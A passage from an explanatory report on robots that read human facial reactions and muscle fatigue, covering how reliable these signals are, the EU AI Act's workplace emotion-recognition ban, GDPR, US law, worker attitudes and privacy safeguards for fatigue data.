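Hayes and colleagues write that nods and smiles seemed common when the robot was correct, but by their own counts both were about twice as frequent when it was wrong. Some mistakes added moves, which gave people more time to react, so the true difference may be smaller. Even so, a robot that took every smile as praise would have counted some of its mistakes as successes. Only the head shake is strong evidence of a mistake, and with 11 participants, its low rate during correct moves could depend on one person.

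The pattern was similar outside the laboratory, with the coffee robot. People visibly reacted to 42 of its 43 errors, according to coders who knew when the errors had happened. They smiled at 60% of the errors, but they also smiled at other times in 62% of the interactions. Smiles were still more concentrated around errors, because an interaction lasted more than five minutes on average and a reaction to an error less than ten seconds. Grimacing and stepping in to help the robot were more specific signs. People grimaced at 21% of errors and stepped in after 44%, and they did neither at other times. The correlation that the reply depends on therefore exists, but each of the more specific signs was missing from most errors.

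Differences between people are harder to overcome. In the dance experiment, the most expressive person reacted 77.5 times (the average of two coders' counts), compared with about 32 for the average participant. Three people showed hardly any reactions, even when they noticed mistakes. If three people in 11 never react and everyone sees the same number of errors, software that read everyone else perfectly would still miss about 27% of them. It might also treat those three people's still faces as approval, just as some robots treat a lack of correction as approval. Another participant frowned, sighed, closed their eyes and looked away, then told the robot it had danced correctly.

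Training on each user could help with differences in expressiveness, but not with people who show no reaction. It might also help with cultural differences, because the robot would not have to assume that everyone reacts alike. The experiments here provide little evidence about that, since all 11 people in the dance study were native English speakers living in the United States, and most of EMPATHIC's participants studied in the same department.

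Personal training also requires examples of each person's reactions to known errors. A robot that makes an error in one of every 100 actions would need about 2,000 actions to collect 20 examples, and someone would have to label each one. By then, the person's reactions may have faded.

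## When does reading workers' bodies go too far?

A robot needs a record of a particular worker's reactions to learn what that worker's frown means, and a history of their muscle activity to learn how they tire. Either record can harm the worker even if it is accurate.

Suppose a robot estimates that a worker's shoulder is exhausted by mid-morning. If the estimate is wrong, better calibration may fix it. But even a correct estimate is unwelcome if a supervisor sees it and gives the next overtime shift to someone else. Better sensors would not prevent that, and they could make it worse by revealing more.

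### One fatigue reading and its possible uses

In the sawing experiment by Peternel and colleagues, the robot used electrodes on a person's shoulder to track a fatigue index, and it took over the work when the index passed a threshold. Suppose a factory installs a similar robot with a threshold of 0.70, and one worker's index reaches 0.72 at 10:42.

| Where the reading goes | What it contains there | What people use it for |
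|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | A voltage | Measuring muscle activity |
| Robot's controller | An index of 0.72 | Deciding when the robot should take over |
| Robot's log | The index, the time and the worker's login | Finding faults and adjusting the threshold |
| Scheduling software | Each worker's average index | Assigning tasks |
| Supervisor's screen | A ranking of workers | Judging performance |
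| Personnel file | A note that this worker tires early | Pay, promotion or dismissal |

The robot can protect the shoulder using only what is listed in the first two rows. The purpose first expands when the log keeps a reading after the robot no longer needs it. It changes again when a planner uses the log to assign tasks, and again when a supervisor uses it to compare people. None of these changes requires a new sensor, so the worker may not notice them. Leaving out the login would not be simple, because the robot has to know who is wearing the electrodes to load that person's calibration.

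A fatigue estimate that is good enough to guide the robot can also mislead people who use it for other purposes. Someone who took on the heaviest sawing, for example, will have a higher fatigue index than a colleague who avoided it, so a supervisor who ranks people by fatigue may penalise the hardest worker.

### The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, prohibits using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 to companies that sell such systems and employers that use them. Authorities can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual global turnover, according to Pingen (2025). The Act exempts AI built and used solely for scientific research, so a European laboratory can still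 run experiments on frowns or brain signals, but a factory could not rely on that exemption to use the same software in production.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret the ban as covering any place where people do assigned work, including factories and warehouses, and as protecting contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. The ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices, movements or heartbeats, so it doesn't cover an AI system that infers anger from the wording of an email.

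The ban also doesn't cover pain or fatigue, which the Act treats as physical states rather than emotions, or the mere detection of an obvious expression or gesture. Software may record that someone is smiling, but if it concludes that they are happy, it is inferring an emotion.

The Commission interprets the two exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic use requires a certified medical device, and safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. The employer must have an explicit need, check whether a less intrusive method would work, and limit how long and how widely it uses the system. General stress monitoring and software for detecting burnout or depression don't qualify. An employer may measure stress or lapses of concentration if these pose a specific danger, for instance to someone operating a dangerous machine, but may not use the data to judge that person's performance.

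The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, but its ban mentions only emotions. The difference matters for robots because much of the research on physical correction is about working out what a person intends.

Lawyers disagree about whether this mismatch means the ban leaves out intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* argues that it seems to. The Commission reads the ban as including intentions because it wants the two provisions to have a similar scope. The law firm Freshfields describes this as the Commission's confirmed position. A labour-law analysis, Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, also favours a broad reading but notes that neither the Act nor the Commission explains how an intention differs from an emotion. The Commission's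 guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question, as the Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

### Four sensors, four answers

The table shows how these rules apply to four kinds of sensing in a factory. "High-risk" is the Act's category for systems that are legal but must meet extra requirements.

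| What the robot does | Does the ban apply? | What could make it high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads disapproval from a face | Probably yes, unless a narrow exception applies | Use under the medical or safety exception |
| Estimates fatigue from EMG | No | Use of the estimate to judge performance |
| Scores posture with a camera | No, if it infers no emotion or intention | Use of the score to judge performance, or to infer a health condition |
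| Infers a preference from a push | Unclear | Counting the push as biometric data and the preference as an intention |

Disapproval is the easiest case to classify as an emotion, since the Act's list of emotions includes both satisfaction and contempt. The European Commission also warns developers not to evade the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. One of its examples is software that infers from a frown that an employee is unhappy with customers, which is much the same as inferring that an employee is unhappy with a robot.

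A developer might reply that the software never names an emotion. Cui and colleagues' EMPATHIC network, for example, rates events directly from facial movements. If a robot used such a network only to estimate the chance that it had dropped something, the output would describe the robot's action, not the person's state of mind. But if the robot used the output to measure what the worker liked, that would be hard to distinguish from measuring satisfaction. Wolters Kluwer's analysis warns that developers could exploit the exemption for obvious expressions by describing a system that infers inner states as one that merely detects smiles.

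The safety exception would seldom help. A robot that recognised fear might back away sooner, but force limits and a stop button also protect people without anyone analysing their faces. Because face reading is unreliable, showing that it is necessary is even harder. Brain signals raise a similar problem. Singh and colleagues described their EEG system as detecting "cognitive conflict", a response to something unexpected, but the Act lists surprise as an emotion.

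The Commission places care robots outside the workplace ban, so a bed-washing robot could watch a patient's face for signs of distress, although it would then count as high-risk. The operator would also have to make sure the system did not harm care workers whose faces it also picked up.

The ban doesn't cover fatigue measured by EMG, because a tired muscle is a physical state. Stress is less clear, because it has both physical and mental symptoms and the Act doesn't classify it. Wolters Kluwer's analysis infers from the Commission's position on stress monitoring that stress counts as an emotion, and argues that attentiveness, focus and boredom are relevant too. A robot that adjusts its speed to pupil size and gaze, as in Manzardo et al., could therefore need the safety exception, even if a robot that responds to a tired shoulder does not. Adding a "mental workload" score to a fatigue monitor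 may put the whole product's legal status in dispute.

Similarly, software that records a back bent by 40 degrees isn't inferring emotion, but it would be if it interpreted slumped shoulders as boredom. Inferring illness raises a different issue. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives a high-risk example of software that infers health from the way patients walk and sorts them by stage of disease. A camera that scores each lift doesn't infer health, but one that sorted workers into those with and without a probable back disorder might.

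### Is a push biometric data?

A push is the hardest of the four cases. An arm under impedance control yields to a push without inferring anything about the person, so the ban doesn't apply. But a robot that learns from the push estimates what the person wants. If the ban covers intentions and a want counts as an intention, whether the ban applies to this robot depends on whether the force reading is biometric data.

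The AI Act defines biometric data as personal data that results from technical processing and relates to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission includes the way people move during a task in this definition, and mentions the timing and pressure of actions such as signing and typing. A push also has timing and pressure, and the robot's software estimates the push by processing joint torques. On this reading, data about a push from an identifiable worker could be biometric.

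There are good arguments against treating a push on a robot's arm as biometric data. The Commission's examples concern movements that are distinctive of a person, such as their gait, but almost anyone could press down on an arm with 15 newtons. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that a recital in the Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, requires "biometric data" to be interpreted in the light of EU data protection law. Under that law, data are biometric only if they allow or confirm a person's unique identification, which one push would not do. A log of thousands of pushes might reveal a recognisable style, so the answer could depend on how much the robot stores.

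The broad reading would also have odd results. A forklift that used the driver's grip on the wheel to predict where they wanted to turn would be illegal without a medical or safety reason, because it would be inferring a worker's intention from hand pressure. Lawmakers justified the ban on the grounds that emotion recognition is unreliable and workers are in a weak position. Neither reason applies well to someone who deliberately steers a machine and can see at once whether it moves as they intended. A robot that uses a worker's push only to correct its motion is therefore probably lawful, but the Commission gives no example of this kind, and a cautious manufacturer could reasonably want one.

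Even if the ban covers only emotions, the definition of an emotion recognition system explicitly includes intentions. So if a push counts as biometric data, a robot that infers intentions from it could still be high-risk, and its operator might have to tell workers that it does this. A robot that treats a hard shove as a sign of anger is inferring an emotion, so the ban would apply if the shove counts as biometric data, whether or not it also covers intentions.

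### When a lawful reading becomes high-risk

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission proposes that systems which measure muscle movement, fatigue, brain waves or heart rate may be high-risk if employers use the measurements to monitor or evaluate performance. The same systems are not high-risk on that ground if they serve purely medical or safety purposes. The fatigue reading from 10:42 can therefore change legal category even if the electrodes and software stay the same. An employer who gives an ordinary system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the legal duties of its provider.

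The word "purely" could matter for robots that share out tasks. The Act also treats software as high-risk if it allocates work according to individual behaviour or personal traits. A robot that takes over a lift only to protect a worker's back would probably fall outside this rule. But some of the planners reviewed by Lagomarsino and colleagues balance time against strain, so they serve productivity as well as safety. If such a planner assigns fewer tasks to people who tire quickly, its purpose would be hard to describe as purely safety. Having a supervisor approve each assignment would not change the classification, since the Commission bases it on the system's purpose.

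These requirements do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them after receiving final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The high-risk rules will now apply to emotion recognition and worker management from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into products already subject to EU safety law from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards, only one of which had appeared by then. The Commission and national authorities did begin enforcing the rest of the Act, along with new transparency rules, on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

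Until December 2027, a worker whose fatigue record reaches a supervisor must rely mainly on data protection and employment law. Member states can also pass laws that protect workers better. The Commission gives the example of a country that forbids emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes. Unions can also negotiate stricter terms.

### Health data and consent under an employer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any reading that someone can link to a worker, whether or not AI is involved. An employer needs a legal basis for using the reading and may not reuse it for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Data that reveal a person's state of health need a further justification. A fatigue index for a named worker probably qualifies as health data. One posture score reveals little, but a year of scores could show that someone has begun to avoid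 straining their left knee.

One possible justification is explicit consent. Consent counts only if people give it freely, which the GDPR's recitals treat as doubtful when one side has much more power or when a person would suffer for refusing. A new employee who is given a consent form with their contract may fear losing the job if they don't sign it. In a footnote to its guidelines on banned practices, the European Commission states that emotion recognition under the medical and safety exceptions will also require consent under data protection law, after the employer has consulted workers or their representatives. Employers must therefore ask for consent that their employees may not be free to give.

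The GDPR also lets an employer process health data to meet duties under employment law, such as protecting workers' health, or for occupational medicine under professional secrecy. In the second case, the fatigue record would go to a company doctor, who could recommend lighter work without showing the supervisor the readings. This would keep the robot's readings out of the personnel file, although the supervisor could still guess the reason for the recommendation.

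A Hungarian case suggests how regulators may handle signals that fall outside the special categories. In 2022 the country's data protection authority ruled against Budapest Bank, which had used AI to analyse emotions in the voices of customers and employees. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and stressed that employees are vulnerable because of their subordinate position. It did not classify the voice data as biometric. An employer could therefore break data protection law by what it infers from a worker's push, even if the push is not biometric data.

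### A different line in the United States

American federal law has no general ban on inferring emotions at work, but the Americans with Disabilities Act limits medical examinations. An employer may require a current employee to have one only if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The employer must keep the results in a separate, confidential file. It may tell supervisors about restrictions on the employee's work and any adjustments the employee needs, but usually not the results themselves.

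Under guidance from the federal agency that enforces the law, one sign that a test is a medical examination is that it measures a person's physiological response to a task instead of how well they perform it. This criterion would divide the four cases differently from EU law. EMG looks like a medical examination because it measures the body's response to the work, while a push on the robot's arm does not look like one. In the United States, fatigue, which the EU's ban leaves out, could therefore receive stronger protection than a frown.

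Illinois has stricter rules for some body data. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written permission before collecting fingerprints, voiceprints, retina or iris scans, or scans of hand or face geometry, and people can sue companies that break it. A camera that maps a worker's face may be covered, but force readings, EMG and joint angles are not on the list. The law also lets employers make written permission a condition of employment, which is the kind of pressure that makes consent doubtful under the GDPR.

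### What workers have said about it

Researchers studying robots have mostly asked people whether they would accept the robot, not who should see its data. The factory workers surveyed by Cherubini and colleagues were open to using a robot, but they were not deciding whether to let it record their bodies. Acceptance can also depend on the targets an employer sets. A few participants in Hostettler and colleagues' study would probably have given up the adaptive robot if they had had to meet a high performance target.

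Surveys about monitoring have found less favourable attitudes. In the Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023), a survey of 11,004 American adults, 61% opposed using AI to track workers' movements, 81% expected such monitoring to make workers feel inappropriately watched, and 66% expected the information to be misused. The survey covered adults in general and did not ask about robots that help with heavy work, and people may object less to a sensor that protects their back.

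The two kinds of result are compatible, because a worker can welcome the robot's help and still object to the record it leaves. To measure this, researchers would have to describe the same sensor to the same workers and change only who receives the readings, for example nobody, a company doctor or a supervisor. They would also need to make sure the employer could not trace the answers, since workers who fear for their jobs may say what they think is expected.

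### Protection against surveillance

The best argument for reading workers' bodies is that it could help prevent muscle and joint disorders, which are very common and which employers must legally guard against. An automatic warning could also help in an emergency. Wolters Kluwer's analysis describes a headband, studied by the EU's agency for safety at work, that detects fatigue and brief sleep from brain waves and immediately alerts the wearer.

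Automatic help also spares people from having to ask for it. A temporary worker who hopes for a permanent contract may not want to request a lighter task. If the robot takes over the heavy strokes for everyone above a certain level of fatigue, nobody has to admit weakness to a supervisor. This benefit disappears if the supervisor receives a list of the people who needed help.

The evidence that these systems reduce injuries is still indirect. The experiments described above found lower muscle activity and better posture scores, usually within a single session, and none followed workers long enough to count injuries. Employers who install such a system today therefore reduce workers' privacy for a health benefit that is plausible but has not been measured.

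The European Commission notes that continuous monitoring through wearable devices may increase stress at work. Workers may also try to influence the readings. A weak effort during EMG calibration makes a worker appear to tire faster, so someone who wants help has a reason to hold back, while someone who fears for their job has a reason to strain as hard as they can. The readings are likely to become less accurate measures of fatigue once they affect people's pay.

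Another objection is that people lose the choice to work through discomfort. A carpenter may prefer to finish a joint with an aching shoulder and rest afterwards, and uninvited help can be unwelcome even if the robot is right about the ache. The choice is less free if the carpenter is paid by the piece. But taking the saw away doesn't make the carpenter any freer, and slower work or a higher rate of pay might be better protection than a sensor.

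### Safeguards that would change the outcome

The most direct safeguard is to process the signal on the robot. The controller can calculate the fatigue index, use it and delete it, so that no raw EMG leaves the machine. But if the robot takes over only when the worker is tired, anyone who reads a log of takeovers at 10:42, 11:15 and 11:40 can still work out when the worker was tired. Deleting the index therefore protects the worker only if the factory also limits what it records about the robot's actions.

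Employers sometimes propose to store only team averages. These protect people poorly in small teams. Suppose four workers have an average index of 0.50 on Monday, and on Tuesday, with one of them absent, the other three average 0.40. If those three were as tired as on Monday, the absent worker's index on Monday was

$$4 \times 0.50 - 3 \times 0.40 = 0.80$$

A factory could avoid this by publishing averages only for large groups and long periods. It could also keep no fatigue records, though its engineers would then have less data for adjusting the threshold.

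If the robot shows the worker what it has inferred, the worker can correct its mistakes. A small display could read "shoulder tired, taking over", and the worker could answer that the electrode has slipped. The display should face the worker, not the whole production line. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system that flags problems only to the worker and does not push them to produce more should not count as high-risk performance monitoring.

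Keeping the results from the employer makes less legal difference when a system reads emotions. The European Commission gives a smart watch that infers its wearer's mood as an example of a high-risk system, and considers it irrelevant that only the wearer sees the result. Yet in its guidelines on banned practices, the Commission would allow call centres to use emotion recognition for personal training if the results never reach the personnel department and do not affect the employment relationship. The Commission does not explain how this fits with a ban that has only medical and safety exceptions, so a robot maker would be taking a risk by relying on the training example to justify reading workers' frowns.

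An override is useful only if people can reach it quickly and using it has no bad consequences for them. Kastritsi and colleagues' robot resists risky postures, but people can push through the resistance without using a menu or explaining themselves. However, a robot that counts how often each person does this creates a new record of their behaviour. A supervisor could read a high count as carelessness, although the worker may just be shorter than the designers assumed.

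The draft guidelines include an example about food couriers that is a good model for handling refusal. An AI system suggests areas where demand will be high, and couriers may ignore it. They face no penalty, nobody records who accepted or declined, and declining does not reduce their access to later work. The task planner in Lagomarsino and colleagues' review would not meet these conditions, because it learns from workers' refusals and offers them rejected tasks less often. This is convenient for a worker who dislikes a task, but a disadvantage if the task pays well or leads to promotion.

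The right to refuse the sensor altogether is harder to protect, because colleagues and supervisors can see who isn't wearing electrodes. If the robot works only with a fatigue signal, anyone who refuses also loses its help. A factory can avoid this by giving the robot a mode that needs no body data, such as taking over after a fixed number of saw strokes. This mode may be only slightly less accurate for repetitive work. In the experiment by Kiki and colleagues, counting cycles might have predicted exhaustion as well as the EMG models did. If a counter protects workers' shoulders about as well, the employer will find it hard to argue that anyone needs to wear electrodes.
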